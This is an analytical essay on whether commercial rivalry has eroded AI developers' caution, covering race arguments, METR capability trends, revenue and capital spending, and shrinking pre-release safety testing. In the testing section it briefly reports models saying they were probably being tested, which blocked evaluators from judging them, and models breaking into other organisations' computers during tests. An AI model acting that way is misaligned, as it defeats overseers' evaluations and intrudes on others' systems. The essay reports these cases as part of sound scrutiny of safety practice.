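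OpenAI also said it was becoming more cautious as its systems approached AGI. It said it would change its release plans if the dangers, including that of speeding up an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits. It wanted independent audits before new releases, and thought the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased computing power. It said its cap on investors' returns would keep it from being tempted to release something catastrophic. It also said the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to rise, which is close to promising that its caution would grow relative to its systems' capabilities.

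The fullest argument for this strategy comes from outsiders. The two people who wrote *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* did not work at OpenAI and did not fully accept the case they were reconstructing. Their argument has four steps:

1. A gradual, continuous takeoff is safer than a sudden one. Safety research and regulation can keep up, and developers can use each generation of models to help make the next one safe.
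2. A gradual takeoff is more likely if AGI arrives soon. Only a few companies would have to coordinate, and there is less "compute overhang", meaning computing power that developers could suddenly put to use to make a large jump.
3. Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. Researchers can experiment on powerful systems, and governments usually regulate what they have already seen.
4. Developers can get through such a takeoff safely, for instance by slowing down together once tests reveal a dangerous ability.

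The conclusion is odd because it gives a developer that cares about safety a reason to hurry now. One reader of the post guessed that a six-month pause would remove three months from takeoff, the later period when AI is more powerful. The pause would then lose more than it gained if a month during takeoff were worth more than two months today. Another reader thought that, for alignment research, time during takeoff was worth ten times as much as time today. If both were right, a pause would gain six months of research and lose the equivalent of thirty. Neither reader had measured anything, but the example shows how someone could sincerely believe that moving fast is cautious.

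Other readers objected that companies can't choose a slow takeoff, because the technology mostly sets the speed and companies can mainly make everything happen sooner. A defender replied with two hypothetical worlds. In one, takeoff is fast, alignment is hard, and acceleration lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1% to zero. In the other, overhang matters, alignment is merely tricky, and acceleration raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If the worlds are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25% with acceleration and 3% without it. This advantage depends almost entirely on the assumed jump from 5% to 50%.

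The second step also supports much of the pessimists' case. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* predicts that more developers will appear if commercial incentives strengthen, and suggests that today's developers may be unusually cautious compared with later ones. OpenAI's defenders and the pessimists can therefore agree that growing revenue will make coordination harder. They disagree about whether developers and governments will learn quickly enough to compensate.

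#### Warning shots against extra time to compete

The same disagreement arose in an online discussion of whether faster AI progress is bad. One participant thought a slower takeoff would reduce accidents by letting developers learn from trial and error, but would also increase the economic pressure to release unsafe models. Another replied that a slower takeoff would produce warning shots (alarming but recoverable failures), and that this clearer evidence of danger would lead to better rules, which would reduce the pressure to rush. The first agreed that this was possible but did not expect better rules to outweigh the extra time for competition, though they were not confident about this.

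Both effects could be real but arrive at different times. Competition affects every release, while a warning shot increases caution only after something has gone wrong and people have agreed on what it meant. The second participant added that slowing progress just before the greatest danger is much more valuable than slowing it earlier. That would favour the optimists if warnings come before that point and companies can still act on them.

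Critics doubted that OpenAI would become more careful later just because it had promised to. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander compares the company's 2023 statement to an imagined one in which the oil company ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want, but only once climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI said it was already growing more cautious and nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet. But it identifies the right problem, which is that a company planning to increase its caution later also decides when to do so, and it will be earning more money by then.

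A company can also learn from experience that it was too careful. In 2019, OpenAI initially released only a smaller version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that the company later called this "outsized caution" and blamed it on the old idea that AGI would arrive as a sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed this account, saying that the staged release of GPT-2 had already followed the philosophy of learning step by step. If he is right, OpenAI used the same gradual approach in 2019 to justify more caution than it later thought necessary.

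A defender could reply that learning should sometimes reduce caution, because precautions against dangers that never appear are wasted. In 2026, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* still called for an organisation that would let the world slow frontier development when safety work needed time to catch up. But the same document lists an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, and OpenAI believed that AI might be doing a significant share of its research by March 2028. If that shortens the time between generations of models, people will have less time to learn from each one.

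### A race for something other than sales

The third group of doubters accepts that developers are racing and may be less careful as a result, but denies that customers and revenue are the reason. Some blame competition between countries, mainly the United States and China, and others blame a belief that whoever builds transformative AI first will gain permanent power.

AI developers have themselves described AI development as a contest between countries. OpenAI warned in 2023 that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do grievous harm to the world. In a public statement, Amodei said that Anthropic had supported President Trump's efforts to expand energy supply "in order to win the AI race". He told ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, that three to five American companies could make models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company had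 now joined them. When the interviewer asked how he could support limits on AI chip exports after years of warning about races, Amodei replied that he still worried about a race, especially one in which the United States and China were equally matched.

That answer is consistent with the race model, in which a developer with a wide lead can take more safety precautions. But keeping chips from China would widen only the gap between countries. The American developers would be as close to one another as before, so they would still have to worry about each other.

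The United States government can also press a developer directly. In February 2026, Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and the two sides were still disputing the label in court that autumn. Nolan reports that the company told investors the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases. Anthropic therefore stood to lose business by keeping its restrictions, but the pressure came from a government rather than a commercial rival.

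Developers who believe that the first company to reach AGI will win permanently would race even if AI had no customers. Some observers think the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI started these companies largely out of fear that somebody else would reach AGI first and use it to impose their values on the world. On this account, revenue funds the race but did not start it, and developers would also have hurried if AI had taken off suddenly.

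#### Are most technologies races?

Alexander's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* questions whether winning a technology race brings a lasting advantage. Thomas Edison made a fortune from electricity, but his descendants did not become dominant, and every developed country now has electric power. Cars and computers followed the same pattern. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, where the country that falls behind has slightly worse planes. A developer two years behind would have a somewhat weaker model and could copy or catch up.

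He makes an exception for a sudden takeoff, in which a self-improving AI might turn a six-month lead into an overwhelming one overnight. But he thinks such a takeoff would almost certainly end badly, since nobody would have time to correct the AI as it changed. He therefore accuses some people of inconsistency, because they treat AI as an ordinary technology when asked to worry about safety and as a decisive weapon when asked to slow down.

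Alexander's argument challenges the idea that a lasting prize drives the race. In a gradual takeoff the prize probably doesn't exist, and in a sudden one the winner probably couldn't keep control of it. Even if the argument shows that belief in the prize is mistaken, that belief could still lead people to race.

His argument also poses a problem for the original prediction. If falling behind on the gradual path only means having a slightly worse product for a while, developers can be careful and should race less intensely. But his examples are about countries. Edison, Henry Ford and Bill Gates all got rich, while many of their competitors did not. A company can lose everything in a contest that hardly changes the balance of power between nations, so companies still have a commercial reason to hurry.

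Alexander also accepted that if careful companies knew how to align their systems, it would matter whether they reached a dangerous level of ability before careless ones, but he thought nobody knew how.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, raises a similar objection to Amodei's view of China. He agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but he asks how a small lead in the best models would become military domination when factories, energy, engineers and alliances also decide who is stronger. If AI became powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. But leaders don't need proof that a lead would be decisive, and may act on a small chance that it would be.

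Karpf disagrees with the attempt to look past commerce. He thinks new technologies develop in the direction of the money, and that in the present race a few barely regulated companies are competing for market share and investors' cash. The American companies are closely matched, which partly supports him. One participant in the online discussion of AI progress estimated that the United States led China by several years, much more than the American companies led one another, and so worried more about a race between companies than one between nations. Amodei's count of developers suggests that China later narrowed the gap, which weakens that argument.

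Someone who thinks ambition drives the race can reply that money and power can both explain it, because a founder who wants to shape the future needs billions of dollars of chips to do it. But writers on the Effective Altruism Forum have argued that investors and suppliers of computing power have so much influence over AI companies that only those that maximise profit can stay at the frontier. If so, even founders who enter the race for the sake of humanity or for power have to maximise profit to stay in it.

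### The questions in dispute

The optimists, the pessimists and those who blame something other than commerce disagree about six matters of fact:

1. **Did money and close rivals arrive before AI transformed the economy?** The prediction needs both. Someone who blames state rivalry or the hope of lasting power would expect developers to spend heavily even where sales did not justify it.
2. **Did developers test their models less, or less well, before release?** Pessimists expect testing to fall behind the danger when rivals are close. OpenAI's argument implies that experience should make it better.
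3. **Did companies loosen their written safety policies because of their rivals?** If the race to the top works, strict policies should spread. If competition erodes caution, one company's loosening should encourage another's.
4. **Why did safety staff leave?** Departures over rushed releases would support the prediction. Departures over distrust of particular leaders would support it much less.
5. **What did developers give up when they showed restraint in 2026?** A costly delay by one company alone would count against the prediction more than a delay that cost little or depended on everyone else.
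6. **Did commercial competition cause the changes?** Governments, personal ambition and the growing difficulty of safety work could have produced some of the same behaviour.

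## Did money and rivalry grow as predicted?

AI has so far improved gradually, and it was generating tens of billions of dollars a year in revenue while the world economy still grew at its usual pace. Investors followed with enormous sums. The growth in revenue is less clearly linked to the entry of rivals, because most of them entered the market before there was much revenue.

### A fairly smooth climb

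METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, keeps one of the longest records of their progress. Its measure is the time horizon: the length of task, counted in the working time of a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. METR describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt self-contained tasks, and for most tasks it takes the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. It then gives a model the same tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures. In simple form the curve is

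*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a human a time *t*, *h* is the horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and succeeded 80% of the time on 25-minute tasks, according to METR results in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). These figures put *k* at about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 roughly a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task on the curve. Even a model with an eight-hour horizon could not necessarily replace an employee for a day, because METR's tasks need no prior knowledge of a project and a computer can grade them.

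The model behind the original ChatGPT had a horizon of 36 seconds in 2022, according to CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*. METR updated its record in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). By then, recent models could finish tasks that take a human about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). A 40-hour week is 4,000 times as long as 36 seconds, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

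The horizon has also been doubling faster. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that it had historically doubled about every 210 days, then every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Kinniment and colleagues put the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

CivAI found that the leading models of 2025 were one to three months ahead of the trend. A sudden takeoff would put models much further ahead. At the historical rate, for example, a model three years ahead would have a horizon about 37 times longer than expected.

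One of the largest apparent jumps came in February 2026. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. At the 2025 rate, that increase should have taken five to six months, so Opus 4.6 was about three months early. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even 66 hours would put the model only about 14 months ahead, a large jump but well short of several years.

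The smoothness of the curve depends partly on how it is measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Long tasks are also scarce. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January took eight hours or more. Still, the overall trend is better evidence than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while an individual model's horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

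A harder objection is that the tasks are too tidy to represent real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared METR-style estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He found that, at an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times Google's. METR's own newer tests also support the objection. Faisal reported that when METR asked models to design evaluations its researchers could use, staff found none good enough, though the best attempt was borderline and every model had been clearly below the bar a year earlier. If Naam is right, practical ability has grown more gradually than the chart suggests.

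#### Still gradual, for now

The best reason to expect a break in the trend comes from inside Anthropic, whose research METR examined in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, also found acceleration on three measures, but mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train on them directly.

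A doubling of speed could be part of a gradual takeoff or the start of a sudden one. Outsiders would be slow to notice a sudden takeoff, because METR's public series covers only released models and a developer could make a jump internally months before selling anything. The first link of the prediction has held through 2026 but may not hold through 2027.

### Revenue before transformation

OpenAI was the first to earn a lot. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, has put its annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) at $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. These are the company's own figures. OpenAI filed to sell shares in June 2026, one week after Anthropic, but its filing was confidential.

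Anthropic started much lower, at roughly $100 million a year at the end of 2023. It gave its annualised revenue as about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and $47 billion in May 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The company's accounts support these run rates, which call for some caution because a company can pick a flattering month. In the table, the revenue for the first quarter of 2026 comes from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). The other quarterly figures come from the company's amended prospectus, as reported in Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

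| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | At an annual rate | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third of 2025 | $1.4 billion | $5.6 billion | 0.005% |
| First of 2026 | $4.8 billion | $19 billion | 0.02% |
| Second of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $46 billion | 0.04% |
| Third of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $68 billion | 0.06% |

The last column is based on world output of roughly $120 trillion a year. Ordinary growth of 3% adds about $3.6 trillion a year, while Anthropic's annual rate of sales rose by about $62 billion. Ten companies of Anthropic's size would together earn well under 1% of world output. Revenue is a crude measure of economic effect, since a customer may gain far more from a model than it pays, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. Even a slow takeoff, by Christiano's definition, would mean the world economy growing at about 19% a year, and growth has been nowhere near that.

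The second link therefore looks sound. Revenue also rises with model ability, as predicted. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes its growth to new models and products that widened use, and that 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage.

### Where the capital went

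Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, build most of the computing capacity that frontier developers use. Some also supply the leading start-ups. Microsoft has long provided OpenAI's computing power, and Amazon and Google are investors in Anthropic and among its main suppliers. The table shows the four companies' capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) in billions of dollars.

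| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (guidance) | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 53 | 83 | 131 | 220 | 78.7 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | 170 | 45.2 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Total | about 155 | about 250 | about 410 | 720–740 | 210 |

The figures for 2023 to 2025 are rounded from the companies' results, with Microsoft's quarters regrouped into calendar years because its financial year ends in June. The 2026 totals and guidance come from Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), a quarterly tally of this spending. They agree with what the companies reported. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives the same quarterly figures for Alphabet and Microsoft and the same guidance for Amazon and Microsoft.

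Spending grew by about 60% in 2024 and 65% in 2025, and it will grow by more than 75% in 2026 if the guidance is right. Fitzgerald thinks it will probably reach a trillion dollars in 2027.

Not all of this spending is for AI. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud business received $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending, or 65%. Alphabet said the vast majority of its spending was on technical infrastructure to support AI. But none of the four companies publishes a clear split between AI and ordinary cloud computing, and there may not be one. Amazon told investors that customers who spend on AI also buy more of its ordinary storage and computing, so the same building can serve both.

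A rough estimate of the AI boom's share is still possible. If the four would have kept spending $155 billion a year without the boom, as they did in 2023, it explains about $575 billion of the 2026 total, or nearly 80%. If their ordinary spending would have grown by 15% a year instead, the share falls to about 68%. Both figures are guesses, and some of the 2023 spending was already for AI, but few reasonable assumptions would bring the share below half.

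#### Spending ahead of sales

There is some sign that companies are spending more than sales can justify, which would suggest a race for power rather than profit. *Amazon's eye-watering spending is overshadowing growth* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business spent $51.1 billion on capital in a quarter when its sales were $46.0 billion. Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell by 70% in a year across the four companies, from $209 billion to $62 billion. It was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter.

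Companies also spend ahead of sales when they simply expect sales to grow, and theirs were growing quickly. Amazon's cloud revenue rose by 39% in a year, Microsoft's Azure by 48%, and Google Cloud's more than doubled. Executives justified the spending by pointing to expected growth. Amazon's executives said its cloud unit could grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years and reach a trillion dollars in annual revenue within five to ten years. Fitzgerald, who counts mentions of superintelligence, recorded none by Amazon or Google. Executives talking to shareholders would naturally stress sales, so this is weak evidence of their private motives, but expected sales growth is enough to explain the spending without a hidden motive.

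Investors can push a company to slow down as well as to speed up. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% after its results, a loss of $500 billion in market value, and Amazon's fell by about 7%. Both companies had missed forecasts, and the cost of AI was one of investors' worries.

### How close the rivals are

Money could have flowed to a single winner. To see whether it produced a race, we need to look at the developers themselves.

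METR's list of measured models from March 2025 to May 2026 covers seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Not all were close to the lead, and Amodei's count of three to five American companies and one Chinese company is probably closer to the number competing for it.

OpenAI's lead was small when GPT-5 came out. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous leader, xAI's Grok 4. At the 2025 rate of progress, that put OpenAI about six weeks ahead of xAI. Measured by 80% success, OpenAI was also about six weeks ahead of Anthropic. By January 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon.

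The gap is harder to judge in late 2026. One reply to Naam's criticism was that Anthropic might be far ahead of the companies whose data he used. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The company said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks its rivals could catch up. If Anthropic does have a long lead, it should be getting more careful under the race model, but the redaction makes that prediction harder to test.

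Releases have also come faster. OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020, GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, with gaps of 22 and 12 months. Between April 2025 and April 2026, METR added new OpenAI models to its list six times, about two and a half months apart on average, and added Anthropic's models at nearly the same rate. METR's measurements lag behind releases and it skipped some models, so the true intervals were if anything shorter. These later steps were also each smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Short intervals are evidence of rivalry, but they don't show whether developers had less time to test each model.

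Price cuts are another sign of rivalry. Anthropic's price cuts and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, but the increase would have been about a tenth larger without them. Nolan suggests that Anthropic may have been responding to competitors' price cuts. Cheaper computing could also have contributed, since some of the reductions came with new model versions.

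#### Two shocks

The clearest evidence that a rival can change a company's plans is Google's response to ChatGPT. Google already had capable language models but had not released a chatbot when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The New York Times reported that Google's management declared a "code red", planned to show more than 20 AI products in 2023, and intended to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and opened it to the public in March. The timing and the company's internal plans point to competition as the reason for the release.

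The second shock was weaker in this respect. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, and charged less than a twentieth of what OpenAI charged for its comparable model, o1. Altman said it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released a new model, o3-mini, at the end of that month. But Altman had already said, before R1 came out, that o3-mini was due around then, so DeepSeek can have brought the release forward by a few days at most.

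The four big spenders raised their capital expenditure by about 65% that year, even though DeepSeek had shown that good models could be cheap. Investors had feared that cheap models would stop the flow of capital, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day as a result.

#### Which came first?

Rivalry is intense, but the prediction was that revenue would draw rivals in, and the main rivals started before revenue was large. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and xAI and DeepSeek in 2023, when OpenAI, the leader in sales, was earning at most about $2 billion a year. The founders may have expected the money to come, as investors do in Davidson's model, or they may have wanted something else. Revenue seems mainly to have kept them in the race. A developer a few months behind could raise tens of billions of dollars for the next attempt, as Anthropic did in May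 2026, when investors put in $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

### Bills that need customers

Anthropic's commitments are the clearest case of investment turning into pressure to sell. The amended prospectus puts them at $895.4 billion, somewhat above Mowshowitz's rough figure of $800 billion, and nearly all of this is for computing power and infrastructure. Some contracts are "take-or-pay", which means that Anthropic may have to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. EconoTimes gives the schedule:

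- $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026.
- About $447.5 billion falls in the period to the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.
- About $213.8 billion, or 24% of the total, belongs to arrangements that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions not yet met.
- Contracts without fixed prices could add another $150 billion to $175 billion.

The commitments to 2030 average about $105 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter, so its present sales can't cover them, even before staff and other costs. The company warns in its prospectus that the spending may not bring any additional revenue. If growth stopped for several years, it would have to raise more money, cancel what it could or resell capacity, perhaps to its rivals.

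A short delay is a much smaller problem. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the quarter, or about 14% a month. If a delayed model set all of the company's sales growth back by one month, the company would lose about $0.8 billion in revenue for every month the lag lasted. The actual loss would be smaller, because existing models would keep winning customers. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to absorb that loss for years.

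Justifying the valuation requires more growth than paying the bills. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculated that a price of $965 billion assumes revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to nearly seven times the current rate. Sales would have to grow by roughly 50 to 60% every year. A company that grew more slowly could stay solvent, but its share price would fall, reducing the wealth of the people who decide when to release a model. OpenAI has had a milder version of this problem. Fortune (2026) described new doubts about its growth after a report that it had missed internal targets for revenue and users, although Friar said that the company was meeting its objectives.

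This spending does not in itself show that developers became less cautious. Much of it comes from cloud companies, which can earn money whichever developer is ahead and even if a particular model is late. Data centres can run safety tests as well as chatbots. Under a take-or-pay contract, a developer that holds back a model has already paid for the computing capacity that customers would have used, so its safety researchers can use that capacity at no extra cost. Only the way developers tested their models can show whether they used their computing power like this.

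## Did testing before release become shorter or weaker?

OpenAI spent more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Two years later, some testers had only days with a more capable model, o3. The two periods covered different work, and outsiders now test far more than they did in 2023, so the comparison, which critics often cite as proof that competition has made developers careless, is partly unfair. But models have also become too capable for many of the tests, and in 2026 several models broke into other organisations' computers while their developers were testing them.

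### Complaints from OpenAI's testers

The first detailed complaint concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. In a July 2024 Washington Post story, three anonymous people familiar with its testing said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, because OpenAI's leaders had already set a launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The testers completed the work in a single week, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

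A representative of the OpenAI team that ran the tests confirmed that they took one week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. The team had held rehearsals in the weeks before and had booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A spokesperson said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" but would allow more time in future.

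The representative also said that OpenAI had planned to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming. This made it easier to act on a bad result, because the company could still launch on time with a somewhat weaker product. But the plan could only help if a week was long enough for the tests to reveal a problem.

William Saunders, an engineer who had left OpenAI that February, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. His account supports the claim that OpenAI habitually rushed safety work, but it isn't evidence about the GPT-4o tests, which took place after he left.

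In April 2025 the Financial Times published a similar complaint from eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. Staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), Investing.com's summary of the story. One person testing o3 said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important", as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. Another source recalled that testers had found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months, which suggests that a test lasting a few days could miss such abilities.

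The sources also complained about what OpenAI tested. OpenAI had committed to testing how much harm a model could do after fine-tuning, which means training it further on specialist data, as a determined criminal might. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports the newspaper's finding that the company had run these tests only on older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, OpenAI gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but not for any newer model. It also tested "checkpoints", versions of a model saved before training finished, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

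OpenAI did not deny that its tests had become shorter. It said that automation had made them faster and that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no common standard required fine-tuning. A few months later, it did fine-tune a newer model, gpt-oss. Before releasing it in August 2025, the company trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. That test was hard to skip because anyone can download and modify gpt-oss, so any user could have tried the same training once it was released.

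According to the newspaper's sources, OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Testers' accounts are good evidence of how much time they had, but weaker evidence of why, because other people set the dates.

### What outside testers had

Evaluators outside the companies have described similar limits on the record. METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5 for about a week before the model's release in February 2025. It had about three weeks with early versions of o3, and wrote that more effort would probably bring out more ability because the evaluation was done in a relatively short time with simple software around the model. It had about four weeks to test GPT-5, which was released that August. The British and American government institutes that tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 also cautioned that their time and resources had been limited.

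Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes testing by Apollo Research, a British organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards.) Apollo received a first version of the model on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release. The model's outputs often included statements that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's real tendencies without substantial further experiments, and it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic still released the model, relying on its own tests, and included Apollo's explanation in the system card.

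Any evaluator could use more time, so a complaint about having too little is weak evidence by itself. But evaluators need the developers' permission to do their work, which gives them a reason to understate their complaints.

The table lists the published figures. Its second row for GPT-4o refers to more than 100 outside experts who tried to provoke bad behaviour from successive versions of the model.

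| Model | Reported time | Who gave the figure | What the time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | More than six months | Developer | Tests and safety training, after the main training run |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | One week | Anonymous staff, confirmed by developer | Tests for catastrophic risks |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Early March to late June | Developer | Outside experts' work, partly after launch |
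| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | About a week | Evaluator (METR) | Access to an earlier version |
| o3 (April 2025) | Days | Anonymous insiders | Evaluations by staff and outside groups |
| o3 (April 2025) | About three weeks | Evaluator (METR) | Access to earlier versions |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | About four weeks | Evaluator (METR) | Access before release |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 days | Developer | Apollo's access to early versions |

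### Why the comparison is uneven

The six months for GPT-4 included more than tests, as OpenAI spent much of that time training the model to behave better and then testing the improved versions. The week for GPT-4o covers only one set of tests and leaves out the rehearsals. The two rows for o3 show that "days" did not apply to every tester.

GPT-4 was a new model family and a big step up from GPT-3.5, whereas GPT-4o was closer to an update, and a smaller step should need less testing. Counting the weeks of testing per year instead of per model is one way to allow for this. OpenAI spent about 26 weeks testing GPT-4 in the year after GPT-3.5. By 2025 it was releasing a new model about every two and a half months, or nearly five a year. That makes about 5 weeks of testing a year if each model had one week, and about 19 if each had four. Calendar time for testing therefore seems to have fallen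 by roughly a quarter to four-fifths, even after allowing for smaller steps. This estimate is rough because nobody outside OpenAI knows which of the reported testing periods is typical.

Automation has made calendar time a worse measure of testing. In 2023, people did much of the work by typing prompts and reading the answers. A program can now try thousands of prompts overnight. Heidecke's defence is plausible for dangers that testers already know about. But somebody has to discover a new kind of danger before anyone can automate a test for it, and the discoveries in GPT-4's third month of testing presumably came from people who kept looking.

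Testing earlier versions can make reported testing times too long or too short. METR's three weeks with an early o3 overstate the time it had with the model that customers received, and if the model's behaviour changed late in training, METR could have missed it. The staff who spoke of days may have counted only from when a nearly finished model arrived, which would understate the total.

There is good evidence that OpenAI cut its testing time, since the company itself gave reasons for doing so. It is not known how much danger the shorter tests missed. Almost all the figures come from one company. Anthropic changed its written rules in October 2024 to require full tests every six months instead of every three, but this doesn't show how long or thorough each round was.

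### Late and missing system cards

Companies can also test a model and not tell anybody the results until later. Several did so in 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Release | System card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
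| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

Google explained that it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experiment, although it opened the model to free users within days. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so did not need a card. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who also advised xAI, said that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, but the company had not yet published the results.

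A late card doesn't mean the testing was late, and none of these cases proves that a developer skipped a test. Writing up finished tests takes little work compared with running them, so a company that cared a lot about publishing on time could have done it without losing much ground to its rivals. Because developers fixed a date for the launch but not for the card, the delays are better evidence about their priorities than about race pressure.

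City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, complained in the Financial Times story that no law made companies tell the public what their models could do. California has had such a law since January 2026, and it requires large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the day they release it. Publishing a system card on time is therefore weaker evidence of voluntary caution now than it was in 2024.

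### More testers and longer reports

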